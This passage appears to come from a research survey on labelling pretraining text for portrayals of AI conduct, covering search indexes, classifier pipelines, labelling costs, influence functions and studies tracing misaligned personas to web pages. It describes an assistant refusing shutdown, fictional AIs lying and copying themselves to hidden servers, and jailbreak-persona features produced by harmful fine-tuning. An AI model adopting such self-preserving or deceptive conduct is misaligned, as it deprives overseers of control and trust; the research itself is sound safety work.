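Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to label data directly by its effect on a model's dispositions. Their forecaster receives a description of a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a type of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery, and estimates the probability that training on the dataset would make the misbehaviour significantly more common. Chen and colleagues checked the forecasts using 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of misbehaviour.

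Chen and colleagues measured success with AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen case in which the misbehaviour increased than to one in which it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. Chen and colleagues reached 0.80 by dividing up the task. One language model read the data and described any harmful patterns, and another rated how consistently and broadly these patterns pushed towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined the ratings with how often each type of misbehaviour usually increases and how often the model whose behaviour was being forecast already showed it.

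This result supports using labels that describe a text rather than labels that predict its effect. A language model's predictions of whether a story would make an AI more deceptive would probably be unreliable. Labelling what the AI in the story does and how the narrator presents it should be easier, and experiments can measure the effect separately. However, Chen and colleagues labelled whole datasets of assistant replies, so their method's accuracy may not carry over to individual web pages. When they removed the replies their method had flagged in an ordinary dataset, models usually did better on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

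### Whether stance is too subjective to label

Readers often disagree about which views a story supports, so a stance label might mostly reflect the annotator's own opinions. Political stance labels face the same objection. Ceron and colleagues had two people label 200 documents from a pretraining corpus as supporting, opposing or neutral on each of the eight issues. Agreement between them averaged a kappa of 0.66.

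That is higher than the kappa between pairs of people on four of Essential-Web's categories, which was at most 0.54, and nobody treats those categories as too subjective to use. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different documents and slightly different versions of kappa.

Agreement on individual issues ranged from 0.89 for environmental protection to 0.48 for restrictive financial policy. Some of this variation may be due to chance, since the sample was so small. It may also be easier to recognise opposition to environmental protection than to decide what counts as support for a restrictive financial policy. If so, labels for texts about AI also need careful wording. "Does the text present the AI's lie as wrong?" leaves less room for interpretation than "Is this text negative about AI?", which could refer to an AI's conduct, its usefulness or its effect on jobs.

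The question should also be about the text, not the annotator's own morals. Two people who disagree about whether an AI should ever disobey an order may still agree that a narrator admires an AI that does. Many of the differences between the sample texts are matters of fact. For example, annotators should seldom disagree about whether the AI in the twin stories copies itself to a hidden server.

Political stance may be easier to label, however, because political arguments often state their position openly, whereas novelists use irony and unreliable narrators and may not want the reader to reach a verdict. No one seems to have measured how well people agree on what judgement a work of fiction conveys about its AIs. If agreement is poor, an auditor could drop the judgement field, which has weaker experimental support anyway, and keep the conduct field.

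Disagreement between annotators can also be useful information. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), which tests language models as labellers of moral values, handles it with Bayesian statistics. A corpus label could likewise be a set of probabilities instead of a single answer. If two of three readers think a narrator condemns the escaping AI and the third thinks the narrator secretly admires it, "disapproves, 67%" is a more accurate label than "disapproves".

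## Extending existing search tools and classifiers

An auditor who wants to label how web pages portray AI conduct first has to find those pages among billions. Search engines and topic labels can narrow the set, and a new classifier can then classify the remaining pages. Nobody designed the existing tools for this purpose, so the auditor needs to know what input each one accepts, what it returns and what it misses.

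### Phrase search

Infini-gram is a search engine that counts how often a phrase of any length occurs in a corpus. As Liu, Min and colleagues explain in *Infini-gram* (2024), it relies on a suffix array, an alphabetical list of every position in a text. Take the text "the robot lied to the robot". Starting at each word and reading to the end gives six strings, which in alphabetical order are:

1. lied to the robot
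2. robot
3. robot lied to the robot
4. the robot
5. the robot lied to the robot
6. to the robot

Strings that begin with the same phrase are next to each other. "The robot" begins strings 4 and 5, so it occurs twice. To count a phrase, the program only has to find the first and last of these strings, which it does by repeatedly halving the list. With a trillion words, that takes about 40 steps for each end. Counting a phrase in RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 20 milliseconds on average, although building the index took two days on a machine with 128 processors.

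infini-gram's *API Endpoint* lists 13 searchable indexes. They cover C4, the Pile, RedPajama, DCLM, Dolma 1.7 and the full training data of several OLMo 2 models, which comes to 4.6 trillion tokens. There is no index for Dolma 3, the corpus behind the newer Olmo 3. A search returns a count and, on request, the matching documents.

Users can also join phrases with AND and OR, but these searches are less reliable. The engine only finds phrases within 100 tokens of each other, or 1,000 if the user changes the setting. If a phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the engine checks a random subset of documents and estimates the total. According to the documentation, a search for two common words, such as "birds" and "oil", may then return zero. So a zero for "robot AND lied" would not prove that no page contains both words.

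A suffix array index takes up several times as much space as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces the index to 44% of the size of the text by storing only one position in 32 and working out the others during a search. This makes searches slower, and looking up a phrase of 1,000 characters can take 25 seconds.

infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* covers the Pile, DCLM and seven Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025. The snapshots contain much more writing about chatbots than DCLM can, and no quality filter has removed any of it. Many pages appear in several snapshots, so adding up the counts would overstate how much text there is. The engine accepts one phrase at a time and matches characters, including capitals. A search for "AI" would also count "PAID" and "CHAIR" in a headline, unless the auditor adds a space on each side.

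Infini-News uses the same engine and can limit a search to certain crawl years. According to the University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world*, Infini-News covers 1.36 billion articles from ten years. It counts occurrences, so an article that uses the word "chatbot" 20 times adds 20 to the total.

All these engines require exact wording. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, built one that also finds similar phrases. It represents each word as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, where words used in similar ways point in similar directions. For two phrases of equal length, the similarity is

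sim = 1 − log_β(1 + Σ(β^(1 − cᵢ) − 1))

Here cᵢ is the similarity of the two words in position *i*, up to 1 for identical words, and β is 10,000. The result stays close to the score of the worst-matching pair, so several good matches can't make up for a bad one. "Gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62, because "gold" and "bronze" score 0.63 and "medal" and "medals" score 0.85. The program builds phrases one word at a time and drops any beginning that never occurs in the corpus, so it doesn't have to try every combination of similar words. It can search 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds, though the public demonstration covers only an English corpus of about 100 billion.

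With this engine, a search for "the computer deceived the crew" might also find "the machine tricked the crew". But words with opposite meanings often occur in similar sentences, so "obeyed" could match "disobeyed". The engine also allows extra words in a match and penalizes common ones only slightly, so a search for "the AI deceived the crew" could find "the AI never deceived the crew". Soft search should therefore find more candidate passages than exact search, but it is no better at distinguishing loyal AIs from treacherous ones.

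### From a model's answer to its training text

OLMoTrace works in the other direction. It takes an answer written by a model and finds pieces of that answer in the model's training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, without crossing the end of a sentence or line.
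2. Keep the most distinctive stretches. The program multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch, so long stretches and rare words get the lowest scores. An answer of 450 tokens keeps 23 stretches.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the whole question and answer.

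OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds. When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMoTrace matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents OLMoTrace retrieves as causes of the answer. A model may have learned a common phrase from thousands of pages, or a habit from pages that share no phrase with its answer. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of the same weakness on computer code. After researchers renamed the variables, OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source of longer snippets, because each new name interrupted the match.

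A model that learned from a novel to hide copies of itself would change far more of the novel's wording than the names. OLMoTrace would be more useful in a case like the early Claude 4 model's, which seemed to take on a persona from published transcripts. If an open model did something similar, OLMoTrace could quickly show whether the model was repeating wording from the transcripts.

### ROOTS and the Dolma toolkit

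ROOTS is a 1.6-terabyte corpus in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, built to train the open model BLOOM. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) offers two ways to search it. Exact search finds a phrase that the user types in quotation marks, and fuzzy search ranks passages of up to 128 words by how well their words match the query.

Both tools return only short snippets, so that nobody can use them to reconstruct the corpus. Snippets can help correct some misleading counts. For example, Piktus and colleagues found 231 references to the "death of Queen Elizabeth", but they concerned Elizabeth I, who died in 1603. A snippet is too short, though, for judging an AI character whose lie comes to light 200 pages later.

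The format of the identifiers that accompany the snippets is worth adopting. Each identifier gives the dataset, the document, the method used to split the document and the passage's place in the sequence, so another researcher with access to the corpus can find the same passage.

Soldaini and colleagues built their corpus with the Dolma toolkit, which they released under a licence that allows free reuse. The toolkit runs a labelling program on documents and stores the labels in separate files beside them. Each label records the document's identifier and where the labelled text starts and ends. A research team can therefore add a label for AI conduct without altering the corpus, and other teams can download the label files alone. Someone still has to build the classifier that decides which text gets the label.

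### Which services still work

Hosted search tools can disappear when a project ends. The table gives the most recent evidence for each.

| Service | Text it covers | Most recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | 13 indexes, up to the training data of OLMo 2 | Outside researchers were using the engine in August 2026 |
| infini-gram mini | Seven 2025 crawls, DCLM, the Pile | Web page running in May 2026 |
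| OLMoTrace | Training data of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 | Its developer still promoted it in December 2025 |
| WIMBD's search index | C4, OpenWebText, RedPajama, Dolma | A January 2026 study relied on it |
| ROOTS search | ROOTS | Out of order in May 2026 |

Tuhin Chakrabarty's group at Stony Brook University is using infini-gram to trace the language of books that appear to be written by AI, according to Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind Dolma and Olmo. Ai2 (2025) described OLMoTrace in its December newsletter as a feature of the website where people can try its models. Willison quotes Ai2's announcement that the tool works with Olmo 3.

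In May 2026, the hosting company Hugging Face listed *infini-gram-mini* as running, but its page for *roots-search* showed a runtime error. An earlier error message indicates that *roots-search* no longer had permission to read the list of ROOTS datasets.

Even a working service may drop an old version of a corpus. According to infini-gram's *CHANGELOG* (2024), the developers added Dolma 1.7 on 28 June 2024 and planned to retire the version 1.6 index nine days later. Auditors who want others to be able to check their counts should keep a copy of the index they used. Infini-gram mini's indexes are free to download and take up about four terabytes per crawl.

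Researchers can also easily search the wrong corpus. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) uses WIMBD's index of Dolma 1.7 to study several OLMo 2 models, and lists Dolma 1.7 as their pretraining data. But Liu, Blanton and colleagues name a different collection, which has 4.6 trillion tokens instead of Dolma 1.7's 2.6 trillion. A search of Dolma 1.7 could therefore miss documents that the models were trained on.

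### A labelling pipeline

Suppose an auditor wants to label AI conduct in a corpus of a billion pages, and 0.2% of them, or two million, portray any.

The auditor starts with existing labels, as *Essential-Web v1.0* did to find programming pages. Selecting two subject codes, for computer science and software, kept 7.5% of the corpus and captured 96.5% of the pages on known programming websites. Keeping only three types of page, such as forums and code, cut the selection to 4.8% of the corpus and still captured 94.9% of those pages. For AI conduct, the auditor might combine the subject code that probably covers AI with formats such as news, creative writing and forums. Crawl dates could separate pages saved before ChatGPT from those saved later. Recall would probably be lower than for programming, because stories about AI are scattered across many topics.

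The auditor then runs a phrase search for the names of fictional AIs and for wording such as "the robot refused", and adds the matching pages to the candidates. This search can find pages that the topic labels missed.

To estimate what is still missing, the auditor draws a random sample from outside the candidates. If C is the number of relevant pages among the candidates, N is the number of pages outside, and *m* of the *n* sampled pages turn out to be relevant, then

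estimated recall = C / (C + N × m/n)

Suppose the candidates make up 5% of the corpus, or 50 million pages, and include 1.6 million of the two million relevant pages. The other 400,000 are spread over the remaining 950 million pages. A sample of 1,000 of those remaining pages would most likely contain no relevant ones. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 42, which gives an estimated recall of 80%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The auditor should also read those 42 pages, because they may suggest new search phrases.

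A large language model then labels pages from both groups using a codebook, which defines each label and gives rules for borderline cases. If an AI lies because its owner ordered it to, for instance, the codebook might require labels for both the lie and the obedience. If readers can't tell from the text whether the AI told the truth, the label should be "unclear". The training set also needs many irrelevant pages, especially misleading ones such as reviews of robot vacuum cleaners. Humans should check these labels before anyone trains a classifier on them.

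The auditor then trains a small classifier to copy the large model's labels. Essential AI trained a half-billion-parameter model this way, using labels from a 32-billion-parameter one. The small model worked without the instructions because it had learned the rules from the examples.

Finally, the auditor publishes the labels with each document's identifier, web address and crawl date, along with the codebook and the classifier. Others can then use the labels for purposes their makers never considered. For example, Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study of how Dolma 3 shaped Olmo 3's social reasoning. The corpus has about 1.26 billion documents, too many to analyse one by one, so the researchers used WebOrganizer's labels to draw 5.68 million documents from all 576 combinations of topic and format.

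### What labelling costs

*Essential-Web v1.0* reports that labelling 23.6 billion documents took about 90,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the processors that run AI models). The job took about a week on 512 GPUs.

90,000 / 23.6 ≈ 3,800 GPU-hours per billion documents

90,000 × 3,600 / 23,600,000,000 ≈ 0.014 GPU-seconds per document

The small classifier labels about 70 documents per second on each GPU, and the large model labels 1.4. The table's estimates of the cost of labelling AI conduct in Essential-Web are based on these speeds. They exclude the cost of training the classifier and paying people to check the labels.

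| Task | Documents | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Large model labels a sample from outside the candidates | 100,000 | 20 |
| Large model labels a training set | 1 million | 200 |
| Small classifier labels a 5% candidate set | 1.18 billion | 4,500 |
| Small classifier labels everything | 23.6 billion | 90,000 |
| Large model labels a 5% candidate set | 1.18 billion | 234,000 |
| Large model labels everything | 23.6 billion | 4.7 million |

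At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, running the small classifier would cost $9,000 on the candidates and $180,000 on the whole corpus. Running the large model on the candidates alone would cost more than $360,000, so a distilled classifier is worth training even after a good search.

Most of the speedup comes from shorter answers. Replacing the large model with the small one made labelling 3.6 times as fast. Cutting the average answer from 791 tokens to 51 made it another ten times as fast, and removing the instructions added a further factor of 1.4. A classifier that outputs a few codes for conduct and judgement could probably match this speed, but not if it also writes a paragraph to justify each label.

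The compute saved by using a candidate set also depends on whether the corpus already has the other labels. Without topic labels, running a topic classifier of the same size would take as much compute as running the conduct classifier on every page. A keyword search would narrow the corpus with less compute.

I would expect the missing pages to be unusual as well as few.

Selecting candidate texts by topic and phrase will tend to miss stories that never call their AI an AI, so labels on the selected texts could misrepresent how fiction portrays AI characters. This method hardly works for finding examples of human conduct, because people lie and keep promises in texts on every topic.

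Auditors can label a random sample instead of the whole corpus if they only want to know how common each kind of portrayal is. If 0.2% of pages portray AI conduct, a sample of a million pages contains about 2,000 such pages, enough to estimate their total number to within about 4%. The large model could label that sample in 200 GPU-hours. Researchers need labels for the whole corpus mainly when they want to remove, add or repeat particular pages in training.

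Midtraining and post-training data are small enough to label in full. For one OLMo 2 model, Liu, Blanton and colleagues count 81 million midtraining documents and 1.7 million post-training documents, compared with about 3.1 billion in pretraining. The small classifier could label the midtraining documents in about 310 GPU-hours, and the large model could label the post-training documents in about 340. These stages may be the best place to start, because the misalignment documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment did the most harm at the end of training.

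### Documents, passages and threads

One label per document works for a short news report, but not for a novel with an honest AI and a treacherous one. Essential AI's classifier, *EAI-Distill-0.5b*, also reads at most 30,000 characters of a document, or 6% of a 500,000-character novel. It chooses some of those characters at random, so two runs on the same novel may produce different labels.

The alternative is to split long documents into passages and label each one. The average document in Essential-Web has about 1,000 tokens, or roughly six passages of 128 words. If each passage took as long to label as a document, labelling the candidate set would take about 27,000 GPU-hours, less than a third of the time needed to label every document once.

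However, very short passages lose context. In the earlier example, the passage where the robot promises the crew that the airlock is safe looks like good conduct. The classifier needs a second stage that reads the passage labels in order, or a summary of the whole story, and corrects the initial labels. The final record could mark the promise as a lie and give the position of the scene that reveals it.

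Sometimes the right unit to label is larger than a document. Dolma, for example, splits Reddit threads into separate posts and comments, so an auditor would have to rebuild a thread from the original data before labelling it.

| Task | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Narrow a corpus by topic, format, source or crawl date | Existing labels, unchanged |
| Find names and fixed phrases | Existing search indexes, unchanged |
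| Store and share labels | The Dolma toolkit, unchanged |
| Record an AI's conduct, the text's judgement and who speaks, in short texts | A new classifier for documents |
| Record similar conduct by humans | A new classifier, run on every page or a random sample |
| Distinguish two AIs in a novel, or find a chat transcript inside an article | A new classifier for passages, with a second stage for context |
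| Connect a chatbot's false answer to a later correction | A new classifier for whole threads |

### Text that the pipeline can't reach

None of these tools can search a private corpus, and many models with public weights were pretrained on one. According to *Olmo 3*, all the leading open benchmarks for one kind of reinforcement learning start from such models, which makes it hard to study how pretraining affects the results. Labels for Common Crawl would describe some of the pages that commercial developers probably use, but not which pages passed the developers' filters or how often a model was trained on them. A developer could run a public classifier on its own corpus and publish only the totals, which would reveal much less than publishing the text.

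Missing identifiers make it hard to combine labels from different projects. The Pile has no web addresses, and ROOTS has them for only some of its sources. Infini-gram identifies a document by its position in one index, so that number can't be used to find the document in another corpus. Auditors could publish a hash of each document's text, which would let others match exact copies. But a different text extractor might keep an extra menu item from the same page, which would change the hash. A web address and crawl date would still help to match those pages.

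Licences also restrict what auditors can share. Soldaini and colleagues released Dolma under ODC-By, a licence that allows reuse with credit. C4 has the same licence, but Ai2's search page for it adds that users must follow Common Crawl's terms for the content. For legal reasons, Ai2's *WIMBD* page offers no access to the Pile or to the image captions in LAION, although infini-gram lets users search the Pile. Publishing labels and identifiers without the text should avoid many of these problems, but other researchers then need their own lawful copy of the corpus to check the labels.

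Labels for web pages also don't cover synthetic training data, such as the model-generated text in Nemotron-CC, and a label for the original page may not fit the new version. If a model turns a novel that portrays a rebellious AI favorably into a neutral list of questions and answers, the list will still describe the rebellion but may drop the favorable portrayal. Auditors would have to check the classifier again on generated text, since it was trained on pages that people wrote, and then run it on the synthetic data.

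## Testing new labels and finding categories from model behaviour

A trained classifier will label every page it receives, even if the label means very little. Before relying on a label for AI conduct, an auditor needs to know whether different annotators would choose the same label, whether the classifier stays accurate when relevant pages are rare, and whether training on text with that label changes a model's behaviour.

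### Whether annotators agree

Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement described earlier, becomes erratic when a label is rare. Suppose two annotators read the same 10,000 random pages. Each marks ten as portraying AI conduct, and five of those pages are the same. Their answers match on 99.9% of pages, mostly because both wrote "none". Chance alone would produce a match on 99.8%, so

κ = (0.999 − 0.998) / (1 − 0.998) = 0.50

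If six pages were the same instead of five, kappa would be 0.60. A single page in 10,000 can therefore change it by 0.10.

*Essential-Web v1.0* had a similar problem with one of its twelve categories, the one for leftover code and other extraction errors. The large model agreed with the reference models on 93% of random pages, and the small classifier that copied it agreed on 79%. Kappa fell much further, from 0.74 to 0.27. Auditors should publish raw agreement and chance agreement along with kappa, so that readers can see which caused a change in kappa.

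Measured agreement also depends on the rule for counting a match. Essential AI's researchers counted any shared label as agreement. Under that rule, two annotators would agree if one marked an AI as "deceptive" and "obedient" and the other marked it as "deceptive" and "rebellious". The researchers also tried a stricter rule that gives credit for the proportion of labels in common, which here is one out of three. The stricter rule made kappa less erratic, and it would suit AI conduct better because it wouldn't give full credit to annotators who chose opposite labels such as "obedient" and "rebellious".

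Testing annotators on pages that mention AI, as suggested earlier, would make kappa more stable. Essential AI's researchers did something similar for science and technology, with a second test set of 871 documents. But a classifier will have much higher precision on such a sample than on the whole corpus.

### Accuracy on rare text

A classifier's performance on rare text depends on its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of relevant pages that it flags. Specificity is the share of irrelevant pages that it does not flag. Suppose 0.1% of a million pages portray AI conduct, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

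| Pages | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portray AI conduct | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Do not | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags about 1.1% of the pages, and only 8% of those are relevant. Reporting the flagged share as the share of pages about AI conduct would overstate the true share elevenfold.

The auditor can correct for this. If *p* is the true share of relevant pages and *q* is the flagged share, then

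q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.1%.

The correction works only if the auditor knows the specificity very precisely. If the auditor's estimate were 99.05% instead of 99%, the corrected share would be 0.16%, and if it were 98.9%, the corrected share would be negative. To estimate the true share to within a tenth of its value, the auditor would have to check nearly five million irrelevant pages by hand.

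It takes far less work to check a sample of the flagged pages and use their precision instead:

p = q × precision / sensitivity

About 4,300 flagged pages would give the same accuracy, provided the auditor already knows the sensitivity.

Differences in error rates between corpora can also look like real differences in content. Suppose that 0.1% of pages in both a news corpus and a fiction corpus portray AI conduct, but that specificity is 99% on news and 98% on fiction. An auditor who used the news figure to correct both estimates would conclude that the share in fiction was 1.2%, twelve times the true value.

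Running the classifier only on a candidate set greatly improves its precision. Suppose a search by topic and phrase narrows the million pages to 16,000 and keeps 800 of the 1,000 relevant ones, so that 5% of the candidates are relevant. The same classifier would flag 720 relevant pages and 152 irrelevant ones, a precision of 83%. It would miss 280 relevant pages instead of 100, because the search had already excluded 200 of them.

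This is probably optimistic, because pages in a candidate set are harder to tell apart. The classifier is more likely to wrongly flag a review of a robot vacuum cleaner than a recipe. If specificity fell to 95% on the candidates, precision would fall to 49%.

Lowering a classifier's threshold to find more of a rare kind of text can also flag much more unrelated text. Essential AI's researchers trained a simple fastText classifier to find mathematics, which makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl by their estimate. At one threshold, it caught 74.6% of the pages on known mathematics sites and flagged 3.8% of the corpus. At a lower threshold, it caught 98.5% but flagged 47.9% of the corpus, so at most about 1% of the flagged pages could have been about mathematics.

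### Whether a label predicts behaviour

The text a label marks may have no effect on a model, even if annotators agree on the label and a classifier assigns it accurately. The most direct way to test for an effect is a controlled training experiment like those described earlier.

Researchers who remove text with a given label should also train a comparison model on a corpus with an equal amount of random text removed. When Tice and colleagues filtered out AI discourse, they filled the gap by repeating documents that had passed the filter, so their filtered model was pretrained on 453.5 billion distinct tokens instead of 500 billion. The repetition probably had little effect on the model's answers, but a comparison model with random removals would have shown whether it did.

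Testing several labels gets expensive. To separate the effect of an AI's conduct from the effect of whether the text describes it with approval, researchers would need four sets of documents: good and bad conduct, each described with approval and with disapproval. Training three models on each set, at the $35,000 per model that Tice and colleagues paid, would cost $420,000.

Researchers could avoid most of the training needed to test a label by changing the text only in midtraining, the last tenth of training. Tice and colleagues found that adding alignment documents only then gave most of the benefit. But the effect of their misalignment documents depended on when in training they were added, so a label that makes no difference in midtraining could still matter earlier.

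### Starting from a model's behaviour

All these tests work only if somebody has already thought of the right label. Researchers can instead start with something a model does and look for the training documents that produced it, which is called training data attribution. Clustering also finds categories without a predefined list, but it groups similar pages and mostly recovers their topics, whereas attribution groups pages by their effect on the model's behaviour.

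In principle, researchers could remove one document, train the model again and see what changed. Nobody can do that for billions of documents. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The estimate for a document *z* is

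influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, and *f* measures the behaviour, such as how likely the model is to give a certain answer. L(z, θ) is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the document z. ∇ means a gradient, which lists how much a quantity would change if each parameter rose slightly. The formula has a minus sign because training on a document moves the parameters in the direction that lowers its loss.

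H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves around the current parameters. In directions where it curves sharply, moving the parameters would raise the loss on the other documents a lot, so adding one more document changes the parameters little.

Suppose a model has one parameter, the gradient of the behaviour is 2, the gradient of the document's loss is −3 and H is 6. The influence is −(2 × −3) / 6 = 1, so adding one more copy of the document to a training set of 1,000 documents would raise *f* by about 1/1,000.

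For a real model, H has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is too large to calculate. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC that treats the model's layers separately. It estimates a small adjustment to a finished model, so it can miss larger changes during training. They also searched only part of the pretraining corpus and did not trace the effects of fine-tuning.

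In one of their examples, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says that it enjoys living and learning. They looked for pretraining text that made this answer more likely in the 52-billion-parameter model. The most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the second was a story about a man close to death in a desert. Another search, limited to text that shared vocabulary with the exchange, ranked first a comic dialogue between the body parts of a chronically ill person.

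All three passages are about wanting to go on living, but only the scene with Hal is about an AI. A filter for AI discourse would probably remove that scene and keep the other two.

A model with 810 million parameters gave very different results. All of its 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with the exchange but were barely related to it in subject. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America, and another was about an Israeli coalition government with no right to "continue existing". Influence scores from a small model may therefore be a poor guide to those from a large one.

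The scores also depend heavily on word order. For a question about the first US president, a passage had significant influence only if it mentioned the office before the name George Washington. The same fact in the opposite order had almost no influence.

### Attribution to a concept

Influence functions usually explain one particular answer, so they can favour documents that happen to use the same words. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) proposed replacing the answer with a concept, such as "evil". They represent the concept as a direction in the model's internal activity and ask which documents would make the model more active in that direction.

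They also show that two much simpler scores are approximations of this method:

score 1 = v · [a(z) − a(z′)]

score 2 = v · a(z)

In these formulas, a(z) is the model's internal activity when it reads a training example, and a(z′) is its activity when it reads its own answer to the same request. The dot product measures how far the activity points in the direction of the concept. Score 2 takes the least compute, but it can be high for a document that matches what the model would have written anyway and so teaches it little.

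| Method | Time for 1,000 training examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Score 1 | 142 seconds |
| Score 2 | 57 seconds |

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four fine-tuning datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured how "evil" its answers were. Concept influence worked best, and the scores that take less compute did about as well as ordinary influence functions in many cases.

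### Tracing misaligned personas to web pages

In a study of persona features published in August 2026, Vetter and colleagues used a score that takes little compute. They wanted to find the web text behind the misaligned characters that models sometimes adopt after narrow harmful training.

They started by making two copies of each of four open models. One copy trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and the other on good advice in the same field. The copies with harmful training gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of test questions, while the others almost never did. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active in the harmful copies:

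Δ(i) = average activity of feature i in the harmful copy − average activity in the harmless copy

Comparing two copies from the same field cancels out features that respond only to medicine or law. The researchers read descriptions of the 200 features with the largest increases in each field and picked 25 to 39 per model that seemed relevant to misalignment.

Next they strengthened each of these features in the well-behaved copy. They counted a result only if at most 10% of the answers were incoherent.

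| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Strongest feature, as described | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |

Random features from the same lists almost never had this effect, so disturbing the model in general does not explain the result. How much a feature increased after harmful training did not predict how much misalignment it could cause.

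The developers of these models have not published their pretraining corpora, so Vetter and colleagues searched a proxy, the million web pages from Dolma 3 mentioned earlier. For 23 of the features, they ranked every page by average activity:

Z(i, y) = (1 / number of tokens in y) × Σ activity of feature i on each token of y

They used the average because a page could otherwise rank highly on the strength of a single word.

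The top pages often told stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Many were fan-site descriptions of fictional characters, or blog and opinion posts on political and moral subjects. Some were first-person accounts of abuse or reports by vigilantes who presented violence as self-defence. Some features responded to text about getting around restrictions, in addition to the features for mockery described earlier.

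To check the ranking, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 pages for one of its features. Of the 23 features, 21 became more active, as expected if the ranking had found relevant text.

As described earlier, fine-tuning produced coherent misalignment when the training data were requests and replies that a language model wrote from the human-written pages, but not when they were the pages themselves. The replies also caused misalignment across models. Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers 10.8% of the time after training on replies based on pages that activated Gemma 3's jailbreak persona. Across the two Gemma models, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high with replies based on the villainous pages as with replies based on random pages.

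The human-written pages failed, but this is only weak evidence that they are harmless in pretraining. The researchers gave them to finished assistants as replies to a user, and many of the resulting answers read like web pages or made little sense. Vetter and colleagues suggest that models learn villainous characters in pretraining and that harmful fine-tuning then leads the assistant to adopt one of them. Testing this would require adding or removing the pages during pretraining, which the researchers could not afford.

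The study also doesn't show that these pages created the features, because a page about a tyrant may activate a feature that the model learned from different text. The sample gave every topic equal weight, so it can't show how common such stories are on the web.

People also influenced which categories the study could find. The researchers chose features whose descriptions mentioned harm, manipulation or mockery, so it isn't surprising that the top pages contained those things. The comparison with random features shows that this choice was useful, but the researchers could have left equally important features out of the steering test because their descriptions were dull.

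### What this means for labels restricted to AI

A label that covers only text about AI would miss most of the pages the study describes, such as a fan page about a human villain. This is another reason to record similar conduct by humans, as one of the six proposed fields does.

Text about AI may still matter, because a feature can help sustain misalignment even if it does little to start it. One of the nine harmful features in Gemma 3 responded to descriptions of AI and dystopian science fiction. Strengthening it produced misaligned answers only 4.4% of the time, the lowest rate of the nine. But weakening it in the copy trained on bad medical advice cut misaligned answers from 35% to 4%, the largest reduction of the nine.

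The choice of test questions may also have favoured human villains. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) lists the questions researchers commonly use to measure this kind of misalignment. One asks what the model would do as ruler of the world, which encourages answers about domination. Another asks for its views on gender roles, and one of the two strongest features in Gemma 2 concerned moral rules about gender. Starting from a different behaviour, such as hiding mistakes in a coding task, might lead to quite different pages.

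### An accurate label compared with influence scores

Paulo and colleagues tested whether a designed label or an influence score better identifies the text that changes a model. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers were misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 runs for each version. The designed label was a harm score from WildGuard, a classifier for harmful requests and replies.

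| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | About 45% |
| Most harmful fifth, by WildGuard | About 45% |
| Least harmful fifth, by WildGuard | About 47% |
| Most influential fifth | About 40% |
| Least influential fifth | Almost 55% |

All the advice in this test was bad, so WildGuard had little to separate. Paulo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with equal amounts of good and bad advice. WildGuard identified the bad advice almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for the influence scores. Filtering with either could now change the misalignment rate, but the researchers report that filtering by influence still worked better, so the influence scores were a better guide to what the model would learn.

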